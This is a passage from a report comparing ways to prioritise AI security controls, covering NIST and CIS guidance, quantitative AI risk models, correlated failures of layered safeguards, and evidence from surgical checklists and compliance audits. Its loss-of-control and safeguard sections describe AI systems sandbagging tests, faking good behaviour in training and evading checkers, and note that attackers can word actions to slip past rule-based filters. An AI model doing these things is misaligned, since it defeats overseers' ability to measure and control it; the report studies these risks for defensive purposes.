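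Adding prerequisites deserved more attention. Dependencies between controls vary less than risks do, and people can check them by reasoning. For example, no organisation can give each of its AI agents a traceable identity until it knows which agents it has. A short list of such first steps would have helped a small organisation get started, and would not have required an estimate of how much risk each step removes.

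Labelling each outcome by how much AI changes it would have been the least useful choice for setting priorities. NIST observes that encrypting model weights is no different from encrypting other stored data, so encryption would have received the lowest label even at a company whose weights are its most valuable asset.

The dispute has no published outcome yet, so NIST's preference for dropping priorities is still only a proposal. NIST had planned an initial public draft for 2026, and Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026) reported in May that a NIST manager expected the profile "sometime this summer", subject to approval. The project's page, since renamed *Cyber SI Profile*, still has the status "Reviewing Comments" and lists the December 2025 preliminary draft as the latest version.

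### CIS keeps an order, and NIST adapts its catalogue

CIS, by contrast, extended its prioritised controls to language models and AI agents in April and July 2026. It could do this more easily than NIST because it sorts safeguards into implementation groups mainly by cost and difficulty. CIS can therefore tell a small firm what to do first without estimating how much each safeguard reduces the risk from AI.

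That makes the CIS order practical, but the order is not evidence about AI risk. The coverage figures for the first group measure protection against conventional attacks, not against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system reads. A firm that uses AI agents can reasonably start with the first group, since an agent on a badly secured network is exposed to conventional attacks too, but it still has to work out which AI-specific controls come next.

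NIST is meanwhile adapting SP 800-53 through overlays, which adjust the catalogue for one kind of system so that each organisation doesn't have to tailor its controls from scratch. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes overlays for five cases: generative AI such as chatbots, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems, and AI developers. The project was called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems until October 20, 2026. NIST renamed it because a September 29 executive order told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", and the planned content stayed the same.

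NIST has made slow progress on the overlays. It published a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI in January 2026, but its project page lists no finished overlay. As of April, NIST planned to release an overview and four volumes of controls between 2026 and early 2027.

Like the existing baselines, the overlays will select controls without ranking them, but the way NIST plans to choose them is promising. For each case, NIST assesses the risks, looks for gaps between those risks and existing controls, and tailors controls to fill the gaps. This comes closer to assessing marginal risk reduction than any of the expert surveys, because it starts from what an organisation already does. NIST expects that most of the controls AI systems need will be similar to those for any other software.

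NIST's method, however, assumes that an organisation already has a security programme, has chosen and implemented its ordinary controls, and checks that they work. For a large federal agency, an overlay could reduce a long catalogue to a manageable list of additions. A town council that has just bought an AI agent, and has implemented only some of its 149 baseline controls, would first have to decide whether to spend its next hour on the agent or on the rest of the baseline.

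## Estimating the effect of AI controls with quantitative risk models

The expert panels rated each AI control separately, without specifying how the harm would occur or which other controls were in place. A quantitative risk model lays out a route to a particular harm and combines estimates for each part of that route. A control's value is how much it lowers the combined estimate.

The most detailed method of this kind for AI comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) object in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that AI developers' safety frameworks set limits on what a model can do instead of on the risk it creates. A model that does well on a hacking test is a source of risk, but the harm also depends on who uses it, whom they attack and how good the defences are.

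### From a scenario to an estimate

The first of the method's six steps is to choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a form of attack. In cybersecurity, the standard lists give 560 combinations. The researchers drop implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence targets, and favour those that are common in past data or where AI is likely to help attackers most.

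Next, they split each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the harm from each success. They then break down the probability of success by the steps of the attack. Narrow steps are easier to match to a test of AI ability. But a detailed model can leave out routes that an expert would account for when judging the attack as a whole, and experts may imagine different versions of the same step.

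The third step is to estimate every factor for a world without AI, using incident reports, case studies and expert review. To test the review, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This suggests that reviewers can catch large errors, though the team tested only one reviewer.

The team then chooses evidence about AI ability, mainly benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Trials that compare people working with and without AI would be more informative, but they are expensive and soon out of date.

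In the fifth step, experts translate benchmark results into changes in each factor. For example, they might estimate how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain type of malware if a particular coding task were the hardest its AI could reliably solve. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. The experts then discuss and revise their answers. One scenario can take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and the field in question.

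The last step combines the estimates in a Bayesian network and draws random samples from it.

### What a Bayesian network does

A Bayesian network is a diagram of events with an arrow from each event to the ones it directly affects. Each event has probabilities that depend on the outcomes of the events that point to it.

Suppose an attack has two steps and half of all attackers are skilled. Skilled attackers succeed at each step 80% of the time and unskilled ones 20%, so the average for either step is 50%. An attacker who passes the first step is probably skilled, which raises the chance of passing the second to 68%, so 34% of attacks succeed. Multiplying the averages would give only 25%. A network with arrows from skill to both steps gives the right answer because it represents the two groups separately. It can also be used to infer skill from results. If an attacker passes the first step,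 the probability that they are skilled rises from 50% to 80%.

SaferAI's networks are simpler than this. Experts estimate the probability that each step succeeds, assuming the previous one did, so the probabilities can be multiplied. Where an attacker can try several routes, the network calculates the chance that at least one works. If phishing works 30% of the time and exploiting a software flaw works 20%, an attacker who tries both independently gets in 44% of the time. The networks don't link the number of attackers to the probability of success, although more people would presumably attack if attacks worked more often.

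To sample from the network, a program picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, calculates the harm, and repeats this many times. The spread of results shows how unsure the experts are about the average harm, but not how much worse than average a single attack could be. Murray and colleagues therefore expect the method to underestimate risks where rare disasters cause much of the harm, and they recommend modelling those risks separately.

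### Nine kinds of cyberattack

A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to nine scenarios. It rates attackers from level 1 (hobbyists) to level 5 (the most capable states) and measures harm in dollars per year. The last column of the table compares the estimated harm with and without the best AI of October 2025.

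| Attacker level | Scenario | Estimated effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phishing and fraudulent business emails | Largest increase |
| 2 | Data theft with purchased passwords | Increase |
| 2 | Stealing login details to sell to other criminals | Increase |
| 3 | Flooding a service with traffic to shut it down | Increase |
| 3 | Ransomware against small firms | Increase |
| 3 | Ransomware against large firms | Decrease |
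| 4 | Sabotage of a small infrastructure site | Increase |
| 4 | Sabotage of a large infrastructure site | Increase |
| 5 | Espionage against state targets | Decrease |

The two decreases are probably at least partly artefacts of the language models that the researchers used in place of human experts. The models' estimates assumed that AI tools would cause some friction for attackers. Their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than those in the original estimates without AI, which lowered the averages.

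The factor that contributed most to the added harm in one of the nine scenarios could be insignificant in another. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, because the estimators expected a shortage of infrastructure and the risk of arrest to limit it. Among the steps of an attack, AI gave the most help with getting in, running malicious code and doing the final damage, but this also varied a lot. A developer therefore shouldn't expect one type of control, such as a cap on how much each user can do, to work well against every kind of attack.

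Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware against small firms. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine took part. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

In the ransomware scenario, the language model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiply, the humans' estimate of the increase in total harm could be more than ten times the language model's. The language model also sometimes predicted less harm from an AI that could solve harder tasks, even though the researchers had told it that such an AI could solve the easier ones too.

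The human estimates were very uncertain as well. In the ransomware scenario, a few extreme values pulled the average so high that at least three quarters of the sampled results fell below it. Experts who disagreed with the group should have given wider ranges, but some gave ranges that were hardly wider. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the estimate without AI, and another gave the same answer whatever the AI could do. All four factors contributed similarly to the uncertainty, so better data on any one would not remove most of it. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the cyber study's exact numbers.

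The study also provides little information about developers' own safeguards, because it assumes that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities. It suggests multiplying by the probability that an attacker gets such access, but omits this factor because attackers could still get past the safeguards on leading models.

### Ranking controls by what they change

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a shorter formula: expected harm is the number of attempts times the probability of success times the harm per success. It calculates this for each type of attack with and without AI, and adds up the differences.

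Suppose attackers use a chatbot in 300 attempts a year, 8% of attempts succeed, and each success costs £1 million. The developer can add identity checks, which cut attempts to 250, or a better output filter, which cuts the success rate to 6%.

| Controls added | Attempts | Success rate | Expected harm (£ million) | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 8% | 24 | 0 |
| Identity checks | 250 | 8% | 20 | 4 |
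| Output filter | 300 | 6% | 18 | 6 |
| Both | 250 | 6% | 15 | 9 |

The filter comes first, and once it is in place, identity checks remove only 3 more, because some of the attempts they prevent would have failed anyway.

This ranking depends less on the assumed harm than the totals do. Identity checks remove a sixth of the harm and the filter a quarter, whatever the starting level. If each success cost £10 million, identity checks would remove £40 million of harm and the filter £60 million, so the filter would still be the better choice. But the starting level matters when deciding whether to buy the filter at all. If the filter loses the developer £8 million a year in sales, it costs more than it saves under the original estimate, but much less than it saves if each success costs £10 million.

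The ranking does depend on the controls' effects. If the filter only cuts the success rate to 7%, it removes 3 and ranks below identity checks. The two controls are equal at about 6.7%, so a developer unsure which to choose should test whether the filter cuts the success rate below that before spending money on a better estimate of the damage per attack.

These controls cannot reduce the harm that attackers would cause without AI. If attackers without the chatbot would make 200 attempts with a 5% success rate, they would cause harm of 10, and the chatbot adds the other 14. Both controls together leave 5 of that 14. The controls remove less if attackers can switch to another company's model. If half of the 50 attempts stopped by identity checks went ahead with an equally capable rival model, the checks would reduce harm to society by only 2, even though the developer would record 50 fewer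 attempts.

Splitting an attack into steps shows which steps a filter should focus on. If attackers already succeed at a step 90% of the time, AI help with that step can raise their overall chance of success by at most a ninth, so blocking it achieves little. If AI raises the success rate of another step from 10% to 40%, it quadruples their overall chance, and blocking that help could remove most of the added harm.

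Anterola and colleagues also ran the calculation with real-world figures. For a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, they estimated that open access through a public programming interface would add about $68 billion a year in cyber harm. To bring this below $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of the public level.

The 1.5% is a useful target for an audit, but it isn't evidence that any safeguard can meet it. The calculation represents each set of safeguards by a multiplier, which the researchers chose without citing data. The estimate also scales with a figure for global cybercrime that could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Almost three quarters of the added harm comes from common crimes such as phishing, and the model doesn't account for defenders' use of AI against them. Removing all the harm from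 these crimes would still leave about $18 billion, so the conclusion that harm from public access exceeds $1 billion is much more robust than any conclusion about vetted users. Ranking a developer's safeguards therefore depends on the least certain inputs.

For biological weapons, the same researchers found too little evidence to give a number. They divide an attack into stages, from choosing an agent to releasing it. Language models mainly help with the stages that require information, and existing tests concentrate on those. The later stages depend more on materials and practical skill, so even very large gains in information may add little overall if an attacker still can't complete them. Some of these later stages can be completed in several ways, though, and blocking one way achieves less if an attacker can easily use another.

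### When safeguards fail together

Multiplying the effects of two safeguards is valid only if they fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much the combined failure rate depends on this assumption. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in 10 billion cases if they failed independently. If the same conditions defeat all ten, they fail together 10% of the time, so nine of them add no protection.

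Dung and Mai compared seven alignment methods against seven conditions that could make them fail. Three methods that fit easily into current training shared almost all their weaknesses. The first trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, the second uses ratings from an AI, and the third has a weaker system supervise a stronger one. Extreme progress in AI ability could make all three fail, because people can't reliably rate a system far more capable than they are, and a sudden jump could leave the AI rater or the weaker supervisor too far behind. They could also fail if a system learns early to fake good behaviour, or if judging an answer is no easier than producing it. Combining the three may therefore add much less safety than their separate effects suggest.

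Combining debate with representation engineering was more promising. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and alters patterns inside a model linked to concepts such as honesty. Debate might expose a system that fakes good behaviour, which representation engineering might miss, but representation engineering doesn't depend on a judge being able to tell which side is right. Both could still fail if a system behaves well in training and differently elsewhere, a weakness of six of the seven methods.

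The analysis is exploratory and is based on reasoning rather than experiments. Like the coverage scores for the CIS Controls, it counts conditions without estimating how likely each is.

Later experiments measured how often safeguards fail together. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested safeguards that check an AI agent's actions, such as deleting a database, before the agent carries them out. Some of the safeguards were language models acting as judges, and one was a set of 174 rules that search for dangerous text patterns. The test included 560 actions that the safeguards should have blocked.

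Two judges that each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions would both miss 1.1% if they failed independently. They both missed 5.2%, nearly five times as many. The rules were slightly worse on their own, missing 13.4%, but the rules and a judge together missed 1.3%, about what independence predicts. Someone who already had one judge and chose the next checker by its individual miss rate would add another judge, and would let through about four times as many dangerous actions as if they had added the rules.

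Yang also tested an extra pack of rules for cloud systems. The pack reduced the rule set's own miss rate by a fifth, but any team of three judges would already have stopped every additional action it caught. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions when used alone, but it caught a few that such teams had missed. These are unusually direct measurements of the difference between a control's effect on its own and what it adds to other controls.

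The rules and the judges may not remain nearly independent against a determined attacker, since nobody in the test was trying to evade them. An attacker who knows the rules can word an action so that none of them matches. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a collection from areas they weren't written for. Some of the overlap between judges may also come from cases that are hard for any checker, and Yang could not determine how much.

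*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) also found that seven safeguards around a language model did not fail independently. The difficulty of particular cases explained much of the overlap in failures. Combining separate measurements of each layer understated how much got through.

### Whether the numbers mislead

The case against these models is that their estimates are guesses presented as measurements. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed the state of the field. Several of its authors, including some from SaferAI, build such models, so they have little reason to exaggerate the problems.

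One concern at the workshop was that adding detail can give "a false sense of accuracy" when the data are poor. Most models assume their inputs are independent, but this is rarely justified. For example, an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Modelling these links is laborious because the number of pairs grows quickly, from 10 with 5 inputs to 45 with 10 inputs.

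The modellers also can't check their predictions of catastrophe against outcomes, because the catastrophes haven't happened. Each model covers only a few scenarios, so its total may be closer to a minimum than to a best estimate of the risk.

The estimates also become outdated quickly. The cyber study's estimates for late 2025 assumed an AI that could solve 55% of the tasks in Cybench, one of its two benchmarks. By July 2026 the figure was about 93%, according to Anterola and colleagues. They rejected Cybench for their own work because it could no longer distinguish the best models from one another.

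Defenders of the models reply that a decision based on words is just as uncertain, but the uncertainty is harder to see. If two experts agree that AI gives attackers "significant" help, one may mean 10% more harm and the other ten times as much. To use a model, they have to give numbers, which show whether they disagree about the number of attackers, a particular step in the attack or the damage. The model also shows which steps hold attackers back, and so where a control could help most.

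Quantitative estimates can also be checked against what happens and improved if they are wrong. Murray and colleagues say one of their models predicts a substantial rise in ransomware attacks per attacker once AI can solve all of the BountyBench benchmark, and that security firms should be able to observe this rise. They also want to publish predictions for trials of AI-assisted hacking before the trials take place. Accurate predictions would support parts of a model, but not its estimate of total harm.

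Jackson and colleagues add that two models can give very different totals and still rank the same controls in the same order. This happens in the invented example, where changing the damage per attack never changed which control was better. Such agreement supports the ranking if the models rest on different evidence. If both use the same benchmarks and experts, they may both contain the same mistake.

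The reply is convincing for choosing between controls against the same type of attack, where errors in the starting level affect both options equally. It is weaker for dividing a budget between different types, such as phishing and sabotage, because the level of each then matters. It fails when a company uses the total to show that an AI model is safe enough to release. That requires a reliable upper limit on the harm, which current risk models don't provide.

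### Why loss of control is harder to model

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they can't stop it. Murray and colleagues have so far tested their method in depth only on cyberattacks, but they believe it could cover loss of control too, because such an event would also have an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm.

The third step of the method is difficult to apply to the risk of AI systems escaping control. Researchers can estimate how much AI adds to phishing because phishing existed before chatbots. Escapes from control have no pre-AI rate for comparison, so the modellers have to estimate the whole risk instead of a change from a known level.

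The workshop's experts also lacked a shared list of the steps in a loss-of-control scenario. Cyber modellers can use ATT&CK, the public database of attackers' methods, but loss of control has no equivalent. Two teams could divide the same scenario so differently that nobody could compare their estimates. Without historical cases, the experts can't tell which scenarios they have missed.

The number of attempts is also hard to estimate. Criminals leave some record of how often they attack, but here the AI system would make the attempts, and a new version might behave quite differently from the last. The system may also evade its safeguards on purpose, so a safeguard failure rate measured in ordinary use could be far too low.

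A system might deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Risk models that rely on its test scores would then all underestimate the risk at once, because of a shared failure in the measurements rather than the controls. Murray and colleagues expect that if a risk model included the probability that a system's abilities are underestimated, that probability would outweigh every other input. Using language models as estimators adds to the difficulty, because they are built in much the same way as the systems they are assessing.

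Researchers can still test parts of a scenario when they cannot validate the whole model, as Jackson and colleagues recommend. Yang's experiment measured one such part for AI agents, how often two checkers miss the same dangerous action. A loss-of-control model would also need estimates of how often an agent would attempt such an action, and how that would change if the agent knew about the checkers.

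## Whether complying with a checklist reduces risk

Risk models estimate how much harm a control would prevent if it worked as described. Regulators, auditors and customers usually ask an organisation to show that it has the controls on a list, which is easier to show. An organisation can achieve this checklist compliance even if the controls don't work.

Checklists serve several purposes. Pilots use one before take-off because even skilled people forget steps. Britain's Cyber Essentials sets a minimum that firms must meet to win certain government contracts. Auditors use checklists to produce evidence that people did what they were supposed to do. One checklist often serves all three purposes, which can conflict. A reminder works best when people can admit that they missed a step, but they may be punished for admitting it in an audit.

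The best evidence on whether lists reduce harm comes from medicine, because hospitals perform huge numbers of operations and record who dies.

### Nineteen items in eight hospitals

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested a 19-item checklist from the World Health Organization (WHO) in eight hospitals, from Seattle and London to Manila and rural Tanzania. The surgical team stops to confirm items aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. The items include the patient's identity, the site of the operation, allergies, and whether the patient has had antibiotics within the past hour. Everyone in the room also gives their name and role.

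The researchers recorded outcomes for 3,733 patients before introducing the checklist and 3,955 patients afterward. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with a major complication fell from 11% to 7%. Excluding one hospital that had a very large improvement, the complication rate still fell from about 10% to 7%.

Haynes and colleagues also tracked six of the safety steps, such as giving antibiotics on time and counting the sponges after surgery. In their figures for each hospital, adherence and outcomes were only loosely linked. Hospitals 1 to 4 are in high-income countries.

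| Hospital | All six steps done, before | After | Complications, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 94% | 11.6% | 7.0% |
| 2 | 4% | 55% | 7.8% | 6.3% |
| 3 | 31% | 51% | 13.5% | 9.7% |
| 4 | 67% | 64% | 7.5% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 21.4% | 5.5% |
| 6 | 1% | 18% | 10.1% | 9.7% |
| 7 | 47% | 92% | 12.4% | 8.0% |
| 8 | 0% | 52% | 6.1% | 3.6% |

At hospital 1, staff already did all six steps for nearly every patient, yet complications still fell by 40%. At hospital 2, adherence to the steps rose greatly, but complications fell only a little. Chance explains some of this, since the fall was statistically significant at only three of the hospitals, but the six steps don't explain the whole result.

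Hospital 5's result is easier to explain. It scored zero in both periods because its staff almost never did the formal airway check. But the share of its patients given antibiotics on time rose from 30% to 96%, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. Earlier studies had found that well-timed antibiotics prevent between a third and nearly nine tenths of such infections.

Elsewhere, the briefings that the checklist made teams hold may have mattered more than its individual items, since earlier research had linked briefings to fewer complications. Staff may also have worked more carefully because they knew they were being studied (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues found that an observer in the room made no difference to the result, but staff knew about the study either way.

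The study had no control group, because surgeons and nurses move between operating rooms and would have taken the new habits with them. Besides the checklist, each hospital had a local leader, support from management, training, and a report on its own weaknesses, so the study tested the checklist together with a campaign to introduce it.

### Ontario makes the checklist compulsory

Ontario came closer to testing the checklist without the campaign. The province required hospitals to use a checklist and to report their compliance publicly. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared the three months before adoption with the three months after at 101 hospitals. It covered more than 100,000 operations in each period, making it the largest of the 13 studies in *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*.

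Deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65%, and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant.

The two studies conflict less on deaths than they seem to. Ontario's figures are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so a worthwhile benefit is possible. They do conflict on complications, because the Ontario data rule out a fall of much more than 10%, whereas Haynes and colleagues found 36%. Ontario's wealth doesn't explain the gap, since complications also fell by about 30% at the high-income hospitals in the earlier study. Urbach and colleagues relied on administrative records, which probably miss some complications, but a fall of a third should still have been visible unless staff began recording complications more carefully at the same time.

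A likelier explanation is that many Ontario hospitals adopted the form without changing much in the operating room.

### A ticked box and a completed step

Facey, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical safety checklist compliance process as a moral hazard*, spent 185 hours watching 51 operations at a large teaching hospital in Ontario and asked nurses how they recorded the checklist. Before the surgeon made the first cut, the nurses had often ticked every box, including those for the final debriefing, which teams rarely held.

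The nurses had good reasons. The hospital wanted 100% of its charts complete, and the province linked compliance to funding but did not audit the figures. If a nurse left a box empty, whoever had closed the chart could get an error report weeks later, when nobody remembered the operation. Surgeons usually led the checklist, but nurses had to vouch for it, and questioning a surgeon could be unpleasant. The form allowed "no" as an answer, but most nurses didn't see that as a real option, and one said the record had become "really only about having the boxes checked".

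This evidence comes from one hospital, several years after the province-wide study, so it can't show what happened when Ontario first required the checklist. But if many hospitals worked this way, official compliance would have been nearly perfect and patients would have gained very little.

Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, compared video recordings of 45 gynaecological operations in Copenhagen with the electronic records. The records listed 89% of the checklist items as done, but the researchers saw 47% done on video. The teams held the first two checks in every operation, so counting only whether those checks took place would have given 100%. The compliance rate for the same operations therefore depends on whether one counts checks held, items recorded or items observed.

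The lowest figure reflects a somewhat harsh standard, because Møller and colleagues counted an item only if somebody mentioned it aloud at the right time. A nurse who silently checked the equipment got no credit. Still, the checklist is supposed to get people talking, and the typical check before the first cut lasted about 40 seconds.

*Mining the Gap* (Turley and Brindle, 2026) discusses a Belgian study of 212 procedures that found a similar gap between reported and observed checklist use. In that study, surgeons with more experience of the procedure were less likely to complete the checklist. Turley and Brindle also point out that ordinary hospital audits are flawed because the person who reports compliance belongs to the team and may be under pressure to report a good result.

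### What the later reviews add

Most studies of the surgical checklist can't show whether teams completed the steps or only ticked the boxes. *Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes* (2022) covers 300 studies and more than 7 million operations, but only 38% of the studies include any description of how teams completed the list. In those studies, the benefits were clearer for communication and teamwork than for patients.

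Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, are more favourable. González Mariño (2024) reviewed three of them in *Safety of surgery*. In these, deaths were 23 to 25% lower with the checklist, and complications were 27 to 44% lower. But González Mariño rated confidence in all three as critically low. Most of the underlying studies were observational, the statistical methods had flaws, and researchers may have left disappointing results unpublished. Hospitals that use the checklist reliably may also give better care in general.

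One of the three meta-analyses offers evidence that actually following the checklist matters. Across its seven studies, complications fell most where staff improved most at the steps on the list. However, *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* summarises a European study of 45,591 patients that found no clear relationship between patterns of checklist use and death rates in individual countries.

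South Carolina invited all its hospitals to join a voluntary programme. Harvard's *South Carolina hospitals see major drop in post-surgical deaths* reports that deaths after surgery fell by 22% in hospitals that completed all twelve steps. This is encouraging, but hospitals that finish a long voluntary programme are probably more committed to safety than those that drop out.

Together, the surgical studies suggest that a checklist can save lives when a team uses it properly, though nobody knows how many. They give much less reason to expect a benefit from requiring hospitals to report that they used one.

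### Better care but the same death rate

Even real adherence to a checklist may not be enough to reduce risk. *Outcomes of a Coaching-Based WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist Program in India* (2017) reports a randomised trial, a much stronger design than a before-and-after comparison. Researchers matched 120 health facilities in Uttar Pradesh into 60 pairs. One facility in each pair received eight months of coaching in the WHO checklist, which covers 28 recommended practices (*The WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist*, 2026).

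Four months after a checklist coaching program in India ended, birth attendants were completing 62% of the checklist items, 1.4 times the rate at facilities without the program, according to Harvard's *Checklist and coaching program in India markedly improved childbirth care*. But in both groups, 47 babies per 1,000 were stillborn or died within a week of birth, and rates of death and serious illness among mothers did not differ either.

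Care did improve, so false records can't explain the result. The remaining deaths may have depended on things a reminder can't supply, such as surgical skill, equipment or a quick transfer to a larger hospital, or 62% may still have been too low. In either case, a manager who watched only the adherence figures would have believed that the programme was saving lives.

### Full compliance in computer security

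Computer security has no trial of this quality, but researchers have asked whether an organisation that follows a standard perfectly would still be vulnerable. In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) read US standards for protecting tax information, payment cards and the electricity grid literally, as checklists. They found 148 security problems that would remain if an organisation did exactly what the standards required.

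They then asked experts at organisations that use the standards to assess 49 of these problems. The experts confirmed 36 in their own organisations and thought another 10 could plausibly occur elsewhere. The researchers also had trouble reporting their findings, because there was no clear process for telling a standards body that its standard had a security problem.

This shows that full compliance can leave serious gaps, but not that compliance is useless, because Stevens and colleagues didn't compare compliant organisations with non-compliant ones. The number 148 is also a poor measure of how much risk remains, since the problems varied in severity and a list of problems has the same weakness as a count of covered attack techniques.

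In *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) combined data on more than 5,000 US hospitals and 938 data breaches between 2005 and 2013. They distinguished substantive adopters, which build security into their daily work, from symbolic adopters, which install security technology mainly to look legitimate. Having more of the technology did not reduce breaches by itself. It worked better at the substantive adopters, but even there the benefit took time to appear.

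This resembles what insurers found about how firms implement controls, but the evidence is indirect. Angst and colleagues sorted the hospitals with a statistical model based on characteristics such as size, age and ownership, not by observing staff at work. A small, old hospital may suffer more breaches for reasons unrelated to symbolic adoption, such as a lack of security specialists.

Security checklists also have a problem that surgical ones don't, because attackers can read a public standard and look for steps it leaves out.

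### The State Department's daily grades

The US State Department tried to replace compliance paperwork with measurement. Federal law required it to certify the security of its computer systems every three years, and over six years it produced 95,000 pages of reports for roughly $130 million (about $1,400 a page), according to Route Fifty. John Streufert, the department's chief information security officer, said much of the information was out of date by the time anyone had written it down.

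In 2008 the department started to score its computers automatically. Streufert (2010), in *Federal Information Security*, described the system to Congress. Software checked every connected computer and server at least every 36 hours for most kinds of weakness, and twice a month for unsafe settings. Each flaw was worth up to 10 points, depending on its severity. Local administrators got a daily list of the most important problems to fix, and their managers got a monthly grade from A+ to F.

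In the first year, which ended in July 2009, measured risk fell by nearly 90% at overseas sites and by 89% at domestic ones. The department also cut the cost of certification by 62%, Route Fifty reports. Groš could not verify the fall in risk when he examined the case for the CIS Controls.

The method sensibly gave priority to fixing known vulnerabilities, which penetration tests had shown were used in 80% of successful attacks. The department also sent the information to people who could act on it, since an embassy administrator can't decide what to fix today from a report that goes to headquarters every three years.

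### What the score left out

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found the system useful but incomplete. GAO's *Information Security* (2011) reports that the score covered only computers running Windows, leaving out routers, firewalls, databases and everything else on the network. The score had ten components, such as missing patches and old passwords, which the department chose because it already had tools to measure them. None of the ten covered physical security, staff vetting or emergency planning.

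Suppose an attacker's easiest way into an embassy is an unpatched router. If the staff fix 90% of the flaws on their Windows computers, the score falls by 90%, but the attack through the router is as easy as before.

The points did not measure risk very well even for the Windows computers. The department could not show how far it had considered the likelihood of an attack, or the damage it could do, when it set the points. It started from general severity scores and widened the gap between high and low ones, but did not adjust them for its own network. A flaw on a receptionist's computer could therefore get as many points as the same flaw on a server holding diplomatic correspondence.

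The score could also fall without anybody fixing a flaw. GAO describes how the department curved scores for fairness, moved points to another office when a local administrator couldn't fix a flaw, and transferred responsibility for some computers from overseas sites to domestic ones. Each site's score was also an average per computer, so if a site with 100 computers added 100 with no flaws, its average would halve while all the old flaws remained.

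Missed scans were another difficulty. GAO checked 120 weekly scans at 15 sites in the summer of 2010, and only 7% had reached every Windows computer at the site. More than a quarter had reached fewer than 40%. After 15 days without a vulnerability scan, a computer got only 5 points, half as many as for a single flaw of the worst kind. The system eventually deleted old results for computers it couldn't reach, so a machine with several severe flaws could end up with a better score if it was repeatedly switched off before scans. GAO made these checks a year after the well-known fall in scores, so they don't show how complete the data were when the scores fell.

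Grades also affect how people spend their time. One official told GAO that the letter grade helped him decide whether to keep fixing flaws or turn to other work. That is sensible if the grade reflects the risk, but an A would encourage staff at the embassy with the unpatched router to stop too early.

The number of successful break-ins before and after would be a better test, but Streufert's testimony doesn't include it. Reported attacks on the department rose from 2,100 to 3,085 in the year that the score fell. Attackers may have tried more often, or the department may have noticed more of their attempts, so the rise isn't evidence that the programme failed. Fixing thousands of known flaws almost certainly made the Windows computers safer. But the 90% fall in "measured risk" is a fall in points, and the department's total risk probably fell by much less.

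Streufert himself said that the department did not regard risk scoring as a complete solution. The department planned to make each grade three times harder to earn by the end of the 2010 fiscal year. This kept up the pressure to improve but made grades from different years hard to compare, as Australia's changes to its maturity levels did.

### Scoring AI developers on their promises

Outsiders checking AI developers have had much less to work with than GAO did. In 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing their models before release and protecting unreleased model weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned eight commitments into a detailed scoring guide and applied it to 16 companies.

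The 16 companies scored 53% on average, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. They did worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

Wang and colleagues scored what the companies had disclosed publicly, so a company with excellent security that published nothing about it would get zero, while one that described mediocre security in detail could do well. Companies have some reason not to publish how they protect their weights, though they could let an independent inspector check privately. The 17% is therefore good evidence that the public can't tell whether most of these companies kept this promise, but weak evidence that they broke it.

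*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve safety frameworks, the documents in which companies set out how they will handle severe risks. It used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%.

Such grades are even further from practice, because they assess a company's written plans. A company could raise its grade by rewriting the document without changing what its engineers do. If customers or regulators start to reward high grades, some companies will probably do this, just as the nurses in Ontario learned to produce complete charts. The grades are still useful for finding gaps, and if a company makes a precise promise, others can later check whether it was kept.

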